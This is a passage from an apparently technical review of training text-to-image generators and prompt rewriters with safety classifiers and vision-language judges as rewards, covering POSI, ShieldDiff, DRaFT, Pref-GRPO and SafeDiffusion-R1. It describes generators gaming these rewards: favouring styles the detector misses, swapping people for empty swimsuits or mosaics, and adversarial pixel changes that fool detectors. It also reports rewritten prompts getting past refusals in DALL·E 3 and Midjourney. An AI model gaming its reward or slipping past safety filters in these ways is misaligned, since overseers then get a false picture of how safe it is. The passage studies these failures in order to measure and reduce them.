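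Actual training may change the proportions. If the pictures the detector misses share a feature, such as a painterly style, updates for many prompts push the same denoiser weights toward that feature. The generator may then draw painted nudes far more often than the original model did. So an error rate from a fixed test set does not predict how often the detector will be wrong about the new pictures.

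Qu and colleagues' robustness tests suggest how badly a directed search can make a detector fail. They altered pictures that each detector had classified correctly, changing every pixel by at most 0.01. Random changes of that size made almost no difference. But when they used the detector's derivatives to choose the changes, over up to 100 steps, each of the five older detectors was right on at most 0.3% of the pictures. LLaVA was still right on 71% of the real images and 59% of the AI-generated ones. These results exaggerate the danger to a reward, because an attacker can adjust each picture separately, while a generator must make its changes through weights shared by all its pictures. The tests most closely resemble training that differentiates through the detector.

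False alarms are also harder to notice in training than in filtering. When a filter wrongly blocks a picture of a bare-armed athlete, the user sees the refusal and may complain. A generator trained to avoid the same false alarms draws fewer bare arms, with no refusal to alert users to the error.

### Q16 as a training reward

Research on safe image generation mostly uses Q16 for testing, but at least two published runs used its output as a training reward. Both trained a language model that rewrites the user's prompt and left the image generator unchanged.

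Wu and colleagues call their rewriter POSI. They first asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for clean versions of 3,561 prompts from I2P and trained LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate them. They then used 842 other prompts for reinforcement learning with PPO. For each rewritten prompt $x'$, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew ten pictures, and the rewriter received the average of

$$5-5f_{\text{Q16}}(i)+\min\big(0.31,\ f_{\text{CLIP}}(x,i)\big)$$

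where $i$ is a picture and $x$ the original prompt. A KL penalty relative to the supervised model, with a weight of 0.02, discouraged meaningless text. Wu and colleagues capped the CLIP term at 0.31, close to Stable Diffusion's average on I2P, because a higher match with an unsafe prompt interfered with safety and made training unstable. The safety term can vary by 5 points and the CLIP term by little more than 0.3, so safety dominates the sum.

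On 300 held-out prompts, Q16 and NudeNet together flagged 49% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures without the rewriter, 38% after the supervised stage and 24% after reinforcement learning. Because Q16 was part of the reward, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with MHSC, which was not. The share of pictures MHSC flagged as unsafe fell from 25% to 13%, also a drop of about half.

The agreement is weaker in some categories. For violent prompts, the share of pictures flagged by Q16 and NudeNet fell by 60% (from 43% to 17%), while the share flagged by MHSC fell by only 26% (from 27% to 20%). Wu and colleagues also combined the rewriter with the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the denoising away from unsafe concepts. The share flagged by Q16 and NudeNet then fell from 18% to 11%, while the share flagged by MHSC fell only from 13% to 12%. Part of the improvement may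 therefore be specific to Q16. But MHSC is a weak check, because its F1 for violence was only 0.53 on the AI-generated pictures in UnsafeBench. It also uses CLIP embeddings, as Q16 does, so the two may miss some of the same unsafe pictures.

A prompt rewriter can work with generators that weren't used in its training. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, rewriting reduced the share of images that Q16 and NudeNet flagged from 45% to 25%. Wu and colleagues also wrote 20 prompts that two commercial generators, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, both refused. After rewriting, DALL·E 3 accepted 18 and Midjourney 19. Acceptance doesn't show that the resulting pictures were safe, and the only evidence Wu and colleagues give of their safety is a set of examples.

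POSI may be difficult to replicate. The POSI paper gives an address for its code, but *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) says the original implementation is not publicly available and instead uses GPT-4o-mini, prompted with written instructions. Its "Zeroshot-POSI" results therefore come from a rewriter that was not trained on Q16.

The second run addresses a limitation of POSI, which rewrites a prompt without any picture as input. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, to look at the prompt and the picture and either keep the picture or write a new prompt. The score of a picture is $R=1-f_{\text{Q16}}+\beta f_{\text{CLIP}}$, where $\beta$ is now the weight of the CLIP score. The reward in GRPO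 training is the new picture's score minus the old one's, plus a small bonus $\alpha$ for keeping the picture. The model should therefore rewrite only when the expected improvement is larger than $\alpha$, which protects prompts that were already harmless.

Even before Q16 was used in training, the supervised stage did better than POSI's supervised stage. With up to three rewrites, Q16 and NudeNet flagged 31% of the pictures, compared with 38% for POSI. Jeon and colleagues report that the full method produces safer images than earlier rewriters and follows the user's intent about as well.

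Q16 can also guide the generation of a single image without training. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (2024) adjusts the prompt and the starting noise during generation until Q16's rating improves. Several vision-language models also rated the results safer than those of rival methods, and the paper concludes that this rules out overfitting to Q16. These ratings are good evidence against gross overfitting, but they can't rule out mistakes that the other models share with Q16.

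No published run appears to fine-tune an image generator's own weights with Q16 as the reward, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Han and Lee, for example, trained a controller that steers a frozen generator and used Q16 only for testing.

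## What happens when a nudity detector is the reward?

Researchers have fine-tuned image generators directly on the outputs of nudity detectors since at least 2023. In an appendix to their paper on DRaFT, a method that backpropagates the reward gradient through the denoising steps, Clark and colleagues describe fine-tuning a generator on the output of an unnamed NSFW classifier. Given the prompt "swimsuit", the model mostly generated people wearing swimsuits before training. Afterwards it generated swimsuits laid flat, with nobody in them. Clark and colleagues describe this result only in words and report no image counts or checks with a second detector.

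The new pictures match the prompt, which never mentioned a person. Clark and colleagues consider the method particularly useful for prompts that, like this one, have both a safe and an unsafe reading. But a user who wanted to see someone wearing the swimsuit no longer can, and the classifier gave no reward for keeping the person. A less revealing suit or a blurrier picture might also have lowered the classifier's score. Training tends to produce whichever change raises the reward most easily from the model's starting point. Photographs of clothes laid flat are common on shopping sites, so the model could probably draw them already and only had to do it more often.

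Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, found more harmful side effects when they ran DRaFT on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a classifier of explicit content, using its score multiplied by −1 as the reward. Some pictures gained visual defects or matched their prompts less well. The model could also lose skills unrelated to nudity, such as counting objects or placing them correctly. Their remedy is to let training change only the part of the picture that caused the problem. From the same prompt and starting noise, the original model draws $\hat I_0$ and the model in training draws $\hat I$. The objective is then

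$$r(\hat I,c)-\beta\,\big\lVert(1-\mathcal{M}(\hat I_0))\odot(\hat I_0-\hat I)\big\rVert_F$$

The mask $\mathcal{M}(\hat I_0)$ is 1 in the problem region and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The penalty therefore counts only changes outside the region, and $\beta$ sets its strength. To make the mask, Xing and colleagues compute which pixels most affect the classifier's score, smooth the result, apply a threshold and enlarge the region slightly. They need the mask only during training.

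Xing and colleagues report less sexual content with little or no loss in other respects. But the constraint depends on the classifier finding every problem. If it misses a second nude figure in the background, that figure lies outside the mask, and the penalty discourages the model from changing it.

### ShieldDiff's reward

Han and colleagues give a much fuller account of training on a nudity detector in their paper on ShieldDiff. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the policy-gradient method DDPO, training only LoRA weights on four V100 graphics cards. The reward combines a weighted sum of NudeNet's confidences with a CLIP score for prompt matching. They describe it in words, but as a formula it is roughly

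$$r(x,c)=\lambda\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x,c)-\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x)$$

where $s_k$ is NudeNet's confidence for body part $k$ and $w_k$ is that part's weight. An earlier version of the paper lists five labels that count as unsafe in both training and testing: exposed buttocks, female breasts, female genitals, male genitals and anus. Bellies, armpits and covered body parts do not count, so a picture of someone in underwear incurs no nudity penalty if NudeNet labels it correctly.

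Han and colleagues describe no KL penalty, so the CLIP term is the only stated part of the objective that keeps the images close to the prompt. Without it, the images lost some quality and matched the prompt less well. Its weight $\lambda$ matters a great deal, but they publish neither that value nor any of the $w_k$.

A made-up example shows how much depends on $\lambda$. Suppose that the model draws three pictures for an explicit prompt: a nude person with a weighted nudity score of 0.9 and a CLIP score of 0.32, a clothed person with 0 and 0.27, and a grey mosaic with 0 and 0.18. If the baseline comes from these three pictures alone, their advantages are:

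| $\lambda$ | Nude person | Clothed person | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.41 | +0.82 | +0.59 |
| 10 | +0.09 | +1.18 | −1.27 |
| 20 | +0.76 | +0.65 | −1.41 |

With $\lambda=1$, training encourages the mosaic almost as much as the clothed person. With $\lambda=10$, it clearly encourages the clothed person most, but it also slightly encourages the nude picture because the mosaic lowers the average. With $\lambda=20$, the nude picture scores highest. Anyone reproducing ShieldDiff would have to find a workable $\lambda$ by trial and error, and might need different values for different prompts.

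*Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the reward $1-p_{\text{nsfw}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{nsfw}}$ is the probability from a public detector that classifies the whole picture. The prompts were literal captions that the vision-language model LLaVA wrote for images from an NSFW dataset, including any sexual content. The reward is easy to reproduce and, with only one term, has no weights to choose. But it doesn't measure whether the image matches the prompt, so a picture of an empty room could receive the maximum reward for any prompt.

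### What ShieldDiff removed and what it kept

Han and colleagues compared ShieldDiff with five other methods. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), fine-tunes the model on the prompt "nudity" to steer it away from that concept. Selective Amnesia treats forgetting as a continual-learning problem, and SalUn changes the weights that matter most for the unwanted concept. SafeGen trains the model on sets of nude, censored and harmless pictures so that it turns nudity into a mosaic. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Han and colleagues used at its strongest setting, needs no training.

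The table's second column shows the share of pictures in which NudeNet found none of the unsafe body parts. The last three columns show results for captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs.

| Method | No nudity found, I2P sexual prompts (%) | CLIP score, I2P sexual prompts | CLIP score, COCO | FID, COCO | Aesthetic score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | not given | 27.28 | 26.39 | 19.6 | 4.68 |
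| ShieldDiff | 97.8 | 26.05 | 26.25 | 24.6 | 4.92 |
| ESD | 99.1 | 24.39 | 25.09 | 21.2 | 4.65 |
| SalUn | 100 | 19.07 | 23.37 | 38.2 | 4.65 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 97.1 | 22.64 | 23.61 | 36.0 | 4.74 |
| Selective Amnesia | 91.9 | 23.50 | 25.91 | 29.5 | 4.82 |
| SafeGen | 83.3 | 24.18 | 26.37 | 20.6 | 4.65 |

ESD and SalUn removed more nudity than ShieldDiff but also lost more of what the prompts described. In Han and colleagues' examples, SalUn often generated a clothed person unrelated to the prompt, much like the original model's pictures for "a photo of a person wearing clothes". ESD generated a wood-like texture for many prompts. SafeGen's mosaics appeared even for the prompt "beautiful woman". All of these pictures can count as successes in the second column.

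The differences in removal are also small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with one picture for each of the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, in which case NudeNet flagged about 20 pictures from ShieldDiff, 8 from ESD and none from SalUn. ESD produced wood grain for so many prompts that ShieldDiff's 12 or so extra flagged pictures may be an acceptable tradeoff, at least for a service that also filters its finished pictures. ShieldDiff did less well on a list of highly explicit keywords, where 97.7% of its pictures passed and four of the five rivals did better.

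On COCO captions, ShieldDiff's CLIP score was almost as high as the original model's, but its FID was five points worse. SafeGen and ESD both had FIDs closer to the original's. ShieldDiff's aesthetic score was higher than the original model's, although the reward did not include beauty. Both changes may have occurred because the model started to draw ordinary scenes in a less photographic style. The aesthetic predictor gives its highest ratings mostly to artworks, so such a shift could raise the aesthetic score while making the pictures less like COCO's photographs. Han and colleagues do not test this, and present the aesthetic score as evidence that training preserved image quality.

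In the paper's selected examples of paintings, sketches, animations and sculptures, ShieldDiff avoided nudity and SafeGen often did not. A count would have been useful because NudeNet makes more mistakes on artistic styles and could have missed painted nudity in both training and testing. In a separate test, ShieldDiff resisted an automated search for adversarial prompts better than SafeGen and Safe Latent Diffusion did.

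### What the removal rate measures

Han and colleagues call the second column of the table the "nudity removal rate", but it also counts pictures that would have contained no nudity with the original model. They give no figure for the original model, so the table doesn't show how much nudity decreased.

Results in *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) allow a rough estimate of how many pictures pass before any safety training. NudeNet found 646 exposed body parts in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures for all 4,703 I2P prompts, and 15 after a later form of safety training. If the test used one picture per prompt, at least 86% of the original model's pictures had no detection. The share must be lower for the 931 sexual prompts, but even if all 646 detections came from those prompts, each in a different picture, about 31% of their pictures would still pass. The two papers may not count the same body parts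 or use the same threshold, but the estimate suggests that ShieldDiff's 97.8% should be compared with a starting point well above zero.

The ESD paper instead reported the percentage change in the number of detections relative to the original model, so a method can have two quite different "removal" figures for the same set of pictures. NudeNet's settings also vary. To match earlier work, *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses an older NudeNet with four unsafe classes on one benchmark and a newer version with six on three others, and its threshold is 0.45 for one generator and 0.6 for another. Comparisons within ShieldDiff's table are reasonable because the same detector scored every method, but its percentages can't safely be compared with those from other papers.

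ShieldDiff has an advantage even within its own table, because NudeNet both measured the removal rates and supplied ShieldDiff's reward. Han and colleagues report no removal rate from a second detector. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) also uses NudeNet to guide training, but it uses a different detector for its main test and treats the NudeNet result only as a diagnostic.

### Why a low CLIP score is not a sign of safety

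Studies of nudity removal often treat a lower CLIP score on prompts that ask for nudity as better, because successful training should lower it. Han and colleagues reject this because the score falls for any mismatch between picture and prompt, including the loss of harmless details. In one of their examples, SafeGen and ShieldDiff both avoided nudity for a highly pornographic prompt. SafeGen's picture scored 23.98 and ShieldDiff's scored 32.34, so SafeGen's would count as safer under the usual reading, even though most of its content was destroyed.

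Their main results support the objection. Selective Amnesia had a lower CLIP score than ESD on the sexual prompts (23.50 against 24.39), but NudeNet flagged about nine times as many of its pictures as of ESD's. Safe Latent Diffusion also scored lower than ESD and produced more nudity.

*BODYBENCH* (2026) provides independent evidence from the related problem of protecting photographs of people against tools that undress them. For the prompt "naked", the CLIP score correlated at only −0.55 with the benchmark's own measure of how well the protection worked, accounting for about 30% of the variation, even though the prompt specifies only nudity. CLIP compares the whole picture with the text, so its score also depends on features such as pose, background and photographic style. The correlation would probably be even weaker for a longer prompt that describes a setting, clothes and lighting.

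A high CLIP score on unsafe prompts isn't clear evidence of success either, because the original model has the highest score in the table, partly from drawing the nudity the prompts request. ShieldDiff's reward also included a CLIP score, so it has the same kind of advantage on this measure as it has with NudeNet. Neither FID nor human judgment of which harmless details survived was part of the reward. Human judgment would be the most direct test.

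Han and colleagues propose combining the two measures in a score they call Nudity Removal Level with Safe Alignment (NRLSA):

$$\mathrm{NRLSA}=\big(1-\max_k s_k\big)\times\mathrm{CLIP}$$

A picture with obvious nudity scores close to zero however well it matches the prompt, and a mosaic gets only its low CLIP score. On the sexual prompts in I2P, ShieldDiff scored highest with 25.27, followed by ESD with 23.90. On prompts from DiffusionDB, ShieldDiff scored 27.12 and ESD scored 24.98. On the list of explicit keywords, ShieldDiff came fourth of six with 15.00, while Selective Amnesia scored 17.16.

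NRLSA improves on a low CLIP score because it doesn't reward destroying the picture. For methods that remove nearly all nudity, however, the first factor is close to 1, so NRLSA nearly equals the CLIP score. SalUn, for example, has an NRLSA of 19.02 and a CLIP score of 19.07. Multiplying the factors also means that good prompt matching can make up for some nudity. A picture with a CLIP score of 30 and a breast detected at a confidence of 0.3 gets 21, which is higher than the score of a fully clothed picture with a CLIP score of 20. Reporting the two numbers separately would avoid this and let readers decide how much prompt matching they would give up for fewer unsafe pictures.

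### Editing pictures and disguising faces

Han and colleagues also tested ShieldDiff on image-to-image generation, where the model starts from an existing picture with added noise instead of pure noise. They generated 800 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from the prompt "a photo of a nude person", then used each method to produce five new versions of every picture. They set the strength to 0.5, so the model ran roughly half of the denoising process. They scored each picture by adding up NudeNet's confidences for the unsafe body parts in it, then averaged the scores over all the pictures. ShieldDiff had the lowest average at 1.29, compared with 1.46 for SafeGen and 1.56 for ESD. Han and colleagues left out SalUn because it badly damaged the images, and Safe Latent Diffusion and Selective Amnesia because the software did not support them for this task.

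ShieldDiff did best of the three, but its result is still poor. A confidence can't exceed 1, so an average of 1.29 means NudeNet found more than one unsafe body part per picture on average. On the sexual prompts in I2P, where the model starts from pure noise, ShieldDiff averages 0.03 in the earlier version of the paper. The gap is probably because the noisy starting picture already contains the nude body, and a model that learned to avoid drawing nudity has had little training in covering it up. Including such starting pictures in training might help, but Han and colleagues did not try it.

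Users can also misuse image-to-image generation to turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude one. In Han and colleagues' example, the original Stable Diffusion and SafeGen did this, while ShieldDiff, ESD and SalUn did not. The paper gives no figures for this test, although it is closer to the abuse that worries most people.

Finally, they replaced the nudity score with rewards meant to stop the model from drawing recognisable celebrities. One version rewarded distance from reference facial landmarks (the positions of the eyes, mouth and so on), another used the face's apparent age, and a third used a face embedding, the list of numbers that recognition software uses to compare faces. The only evidence is a set of pictures of one singer, whose face changes under each reward. As with the swimsuit, the model can earn each reward in more than one way. For example, an older version of the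 singer would earn a high age reward but might still be easy to recognise. The embedding comes closest to measuring identity, but the pictures would still need testing with different recognition software and with people who know the singer's face.

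## Can a vision-language model serve as the safety judge?

NudeNet detects the same body parts in every picture, regardless of context. A vision-language model takes a written question along with the picture, so the same model can check for nudity in one training run and gore in the next, or make an exception for medical diagrams. In 2023, Black and colleagues used LLaVA's descriptions of a generator's pictures as the basis for a reward, but to improve prompt matching rather than safety. Safety rewards of this kind are still rare, and most of the evidence about them comes from tests of the judges rather than from generators trained on their judgments.

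### From a verdict to a number

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, but a vision-language judge produces text. The simplest conversion is to ask the judge a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this picture contain nudity?", and give a reward of 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes". The prompt must also specify how to classify borderline cases. For example, *SafeCap* (2026), which trains a model to caption images, uses a judge to compare two answers to a question about an image, one from a model that saw the image and one from a model that read only the caption. The judge returns 1 if both answers recognise a risk, or if neither does and neither contains harmful advice. Its instructions count either a refusal or a safer suggestion as recognising the risk. A judge for an image generator would need similar instructions about statues, swimwear and breastfeeding.

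A yes-or-no answer hides how close the decision was. Before a model writes a word, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. If the judge's weights are open, the trainer can use these probabilities directly:

$$r=\frac{p(\text{no})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}$$

If "no" has a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.3, with the rest spread over other words, the reward is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.67. Two pictures that both fail the written test can now earn different rewards. But GRPO magnifies even meaningless differences between these rewards, as it does with a detector's confidence.

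A rubric asks for a grade. *SafeGRPO* (2025), which deals with chat models that accept images, has a prompt that requests a safety score from 0 to 10 for an image, another for the accompanying text and a third for the two together, plus the judge's certainty about each. The combined score covers cases where an image and a text are harmless separately but harmful together. With an image generator, the text would be the user's prompt. Written grades are whole numbers, so similar pictures often tie. The trainer can break many of these ties by averaging over the grades the judge might have written:

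$$r=\sum_{k=0}^{10}k\,p(k)$$

Suppose grade 3 is the most likely grade for two pictures, with a probability of 0.6 each. If the remaining 0.4 falls on grade 4 for one and grade 1 for the other, their rewards are 3.4 and 2.2.

Guard models are vision-language models fine-tuned for moderation. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich et al., 2024) trained a family of them, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on images labelled by experts. Each model takes an image and a written safety policy, which the user can change, and outputs a rating, a category and a rationale. A trainer could convert this output into a reward by assigning 1 to a safe rating and a lower value to each unsafe category, for example 0.5 for mild nudity and 0 for gore. The rationale does not affect the reward, but it helps a person check the model's judgement. Google's ShieldGemma 2 and the vision versions of Meta's Llama Guard are also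 guard models, but the comparisons described below did not include them.

A vision-language judge can also score images without generating text. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, built LLaVA-Reward, which takes an image and its prompt and returns a single number. They started from Phi-3.5-vision, a model with 4.2 billion parameters, and replaced its word-prediction step with a small trained module, the reward head. Through cross-attention, the head uses the model's internal representation of the last input token to look up relevant image features. A linear layer then produces the reward. The head uses image features from an early point in the network because they become diluted in deeper layers.

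For safety, they trained the head on about 8,100 pictures from UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues' benchmark, each labelled safe or unsafe. With $\sigma$ as the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the loss for one safe picture and one unsafe picture is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x_{\text{safe}},c)\big)-\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x_{\text{unsafe}},c))\big)$$

Reducing the loss raises the rewards of safe pictures and lowers those of unsafe ones. The labels are binary, but the reward can take any value, so it can rank two pictures labeled unsafe. For prompt matching and image defects, Zhou and colleagues instead trained the head on pairs, with the loss $-\log\sigma\big((r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{worse}})/T\big)$, where the temperature $T$ sets how strongly the loss depends on the difference between the two rewards.

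### Choosing between two pictures

People often find it easier to say which of two pictures is better than to grade each one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, built a reward on this idea. For each prompt, the generator draws $G$ pictures, and a vision-language model compares them in pairs. The reward for picture $i$ is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}\,(x_i\succ x_j)$$

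If the judge ranks eight pictures consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The GRPO advantages are then evenly spaced from −1.53 to +1.53, however large or small the real differences are.

When all eight pictures are unsafe, the least unsafe one still wins, which gives the generator a direction to improve in. But when all eight are safe, the judge must still pick winners, and the generator receives an equally strong push towards features unrelated to safety. The average win rate is also always 0.5, so the reward curve cannot show whether training is working. A trainer could add an absolute test and skip any group in which every picture passes.

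Wang and colleagues tested the method on prompt matching and image quality, not safety. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model, with eight pictures per prompt, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score it on their own benchmark of 600 prompts. The original model scored 61.3. Training on individual grades from a judge called UnifiedReward raised the score to 63.6, but the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style while the reward kept rising. Training instead on pairwise comparisons from a related judge gave a score of 69.5 without the drift.

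One experiment separated the effect of win rates from that of the new judge by converting UnifiedReward's individual grades into win rates. This removed much of the dark drift but raised the score only to 64.3. So the win rates explain much of the improvement in stability, while most of the gain in prompt matching seems to come from a judge that sees both pictures at once.

Random errors in the verdicts also had little effect. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, the score fell from 69.5 to 67.9. Random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for painted nudes over photographed ones, would not.

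### How often do the judges get safety right?

In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) compared judges on pairs of pictures in which one is clearly safer. A good judge should score the safer picture higher. For violent, shocking and disgusting content, they took prompts from I2P, had GPT-3.5 remove the one or two most toxic words, and used the image generator SDXL to make a picture from each version of the prompt. For sexual content, they collected explicit images and painted over the explicit areas with something that suited the scene. Human experts checked the pairs.

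A judge can also give both pictures the same score, so the benchmark reports accuracy both with ties counted as errors and with ties left out. Zhou and colleagues later ran LLaVA-Reward and LlavaGuard on the same pairs. The last column below is the first accuracy divided by the second, which roughly estimates how often each judge gave the two pictures different scores.

| Judge | Accuracy, ties as errors (%) | Accuracy, ties left out (%) | Pairs with different scores (%) |
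|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 100.0 | 35 |
| GPT-4V | 26.5 | 97.6 | 27 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 13.4 | 78.9 | 17 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 30.7 | 60.7 | 51 |
| LlavaGuard, 7B | 5.6 | 90.9 | 6 |
| LLaVA-Reward, 4.2B | 55.2 | 92.1 | 60 |
| LLaVA-Reward, 8.2B | 59.2 | 93.6 | 63 |
| CLIP score | 12.7 | 33.3 | 38 |
| PickScore | 37.2 | 42.2 | 88 |

GPT-4o never preferred the less safe picture, but it tied on about two-thirds of the pairs. Such ties may not matter in a filter, but in GRPO they give the safer picture no advantage over the other. LlavaGuard tied even more often, separating only about 6% of the pairs. LLaVA-Reward was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o on the pairs it separated, but it separated almost twice as many.

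CLIP score and PickScore, a CLIP-based model of human preferences, gave the higher score to the less safe picture more often than to the safer one, probably because they reward matching the prompt and many of these prompts ask for the unsafe content. A later edition of the benchmark, also titled *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025), again found that vision-language models give more accurate feedback on safety than small scoring models like these.

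LlavaGuard came much closer to the LLaVA-Reward models when labeling single pictures than when comparing pairs, so its many ties don't mean its judgment is poor in general. On the single pictures of the Socio-Moral Image Database, its F1 was 69.5 out of 100, compared with 75.7 for the smaller LLaVA-Reward model and 78.1 for the larger one. Much of the difference between the two tasks may come from LlavaGuard's output format, because a two-valued rating can't rank two pictures that it rates the same. Using the probability LlavaGuard gives the word "unsafe" might break most of the ties, but Zhou and colleagues tested only its written ratings. They tested two other judges that use the probability of "yes", but only on prompt matching.

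The figures warrant some caution because Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy in the original results falls from 26.8% to 7.1% when ties are left out, which is impossible if both figures describe the same comparisons. The general-purpose judges in the table are also old, and current models would probably do better. In a more recent test, again not of safety, Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and five people whether pictures met 400 specific requirements, such as a particular colour or position. Gemini agreed with the human majority 83% of the time, and agreement among the people was 92%.

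### Generators trained on the judges' feedback

A judge's accuracy on prepared pairs does not show what a generator will learn from it. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on feedback from a different judge. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the picture the judge preferred in each pair, relative to the one it rejected. Human raters then ranked the six models' pictures for 100 safety prompts from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

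| Judge that supplied the feedback | Average safety rank | Share of first-place votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 1.64 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.89 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4V | 1.94 | 16.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.10 | 16.2 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | 2.35 | 15.3 |
| HPS v2.1 (a CLIP-based preference model) | 2.39 | 15.4 |

The order roughly follows the judges' accuracy with ties left out, except that Gemini Ultra's feedback gave the best result even though GPT-4o was more accurate. The differences are small. If the raters had no preference, each model would get 16.7% of the votes, and every model is within about two points of that. Six distinct ranks would average 3.5, but the ranks here average about 2.1, so the raters must have tied many pictures. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 was not among the six, so the experiment compares the judges but doesn't show that any of them made the generator safer.

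Chen and colleagues also trained some generators with DDPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier, apparently to improve prompt matching. With GPT-4o's feedback, the average rank was about the same under both methods (2.20 for DPO and 2.28 for DDPO). With Claude 3 Opus's feedback, it was worse under DDPO (5.17) than under DPO (3.00). One possible reason is that DDPO keeps drawing new pictures and sending them to the judge, so the generator has more chances to produce pictures that the judge wrongly favors. But Chen and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and this is only one comparison. They conclude more generally that DPO was more stable.

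Zhou and colleagues used LLaVA-Reward to choose between partly finished images during generation, which made the results match their prompts better. They did not repeat the test for safety, and they have not trained a generator on LLaVA-Reward.

### A penalty of −5

An experiment in *SafeDiffusion-R1* gives the clearest evidence on using a vision-language model as a safety judge in reinforcement learning. It trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GRPO, using a basic reward from SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to avoid unsafe content. This reward favored pictures that matched about 7,000 harmless prompts and penalized pictures that matched about 1,900 prompts asking for nudity. A second run also subtracted a fixed amount, for example 5, from the reward whenever LLaVA judged that a picture matched an unsafe description.

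| Reward | Mean unsafe score | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
| SafeCLIP | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.59 |
| SafeCLIP and LLaVA penalty | 0.151 | 28.44 | 103.40 |
| CLIP score × −1, unsafe prompts only | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |

The penalty lowered the mean unsafe score by 39%. That score came from NudeNet, which was not used in either reward, so the drop is better evidence of a real reduction in nudity than a drop in a LLaVA score would be. But FID rose by 3.8 points and the CLIP score fell slightly.

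*SafeDiffusion-R1* attributes the worse FID to the "discrete, non-differentiable nature" of the penalty. Non-differentiability does not explain the difference between the two runs, because a policy gradient never differentiates the reward, whether the reward is the penalty or the SafeCLIP score.

Discreteness is a more plausible cause, but it can't be the whole explanation. The run in the last row of the table used a continuous reward, and its FID is far worse. That run had no harmless prompts, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that a continuous penalty can also ruin images. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the judge's verdicts were also discrete, and image quality improved.

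The size of the penalty may matter more. Ordinary rewards in *SafeDiffusion-R1* are around 0.25 to 0.30, so a deduction of 5 is roughly twenty times the reward. The experiment used four pictures per prompt. The table below gives the GRPO advantages for an invented group in which pictures A to D have rewards of 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25 before the penalty, and LLaVA flags only D.

| Penalty | A | B | C | D (flagged) |
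|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.43 | +0.39 | −0.65 | −1.17 |
| 0.05 | +1.07 | +0.53 | 0.00 | −1.60 |
| 5 | +0.59 | +0.58 | +0.57 | −1.73 |

Without a penalty, training encourages A strongly and discourages C. With a penalty of 5, it encourages A, B and C almost equally, because the differences between them are tiny compared with the gap between them and D. The group then provides little information about which picture best matches the prompt. A penalty of 0.05 still makes D clearly the worst but preserves more of the differences among the others. If LLaVA flags all four pictures, the penalty cancels out.

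Judging errors probably contribute as well. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports that the penalty sometimes applied to borderline safe pictures, and that training then occasionally produced distorted ones. In the example, mistakenly flagging D would give a harmless picture an advantage of −1.73, however good it was. This is one way a discrete penalty could do harm, since a graded score would penalize the picture less if LLaVA was unsure about it.

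The increase in FID may also be partly due to chance. The paper reports only one run per setting. FID varied from 91.8 to 99.6 when only the number of harmless prompts changed, a wider range than the 3.8-point increase. A better test would repeat the LLaVA run several times with penalties of different sizes, then replace the yes-or-no verdict with LLaVA's probability of "yes" while keeping the average penalty the same.

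This may be the only published GRPO experiment in which a vision-language judge penalises an image generator for unsafe pictures, but *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* counts more than 200 papers in the wider field, so there could well be others. *SafeCap* and *SafeGRPO* also use reinforcement learning and safety judgments, but for models that interpret images.

### Flexibility, time and bias

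The main advantage of a vision-language judge is that developers can change its definition of "unsafe" without new training data. A developer who wants to allow nudity in classical paintings can write that into LlavaGuard's policy, and Helff and colleagues report that the model follows different policies more accurately than other guard models and general vision-language models. This saves less work in training than in filtering, because a generator trained under the old policy needs another round of reinforcement learning, while a filter can apply the new policy immediately.

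LLaVA-Reward gives up this flexibility. It takes no written instructions, so its idea of safety comes from the labels in UnsafeBench, and a new policy requires newly labelled pictures and another round of training for the judge. In return, it separates similar pictures better and runs faster. Zhou and colleagues measured these average times per picture:

| Judge | Output | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|
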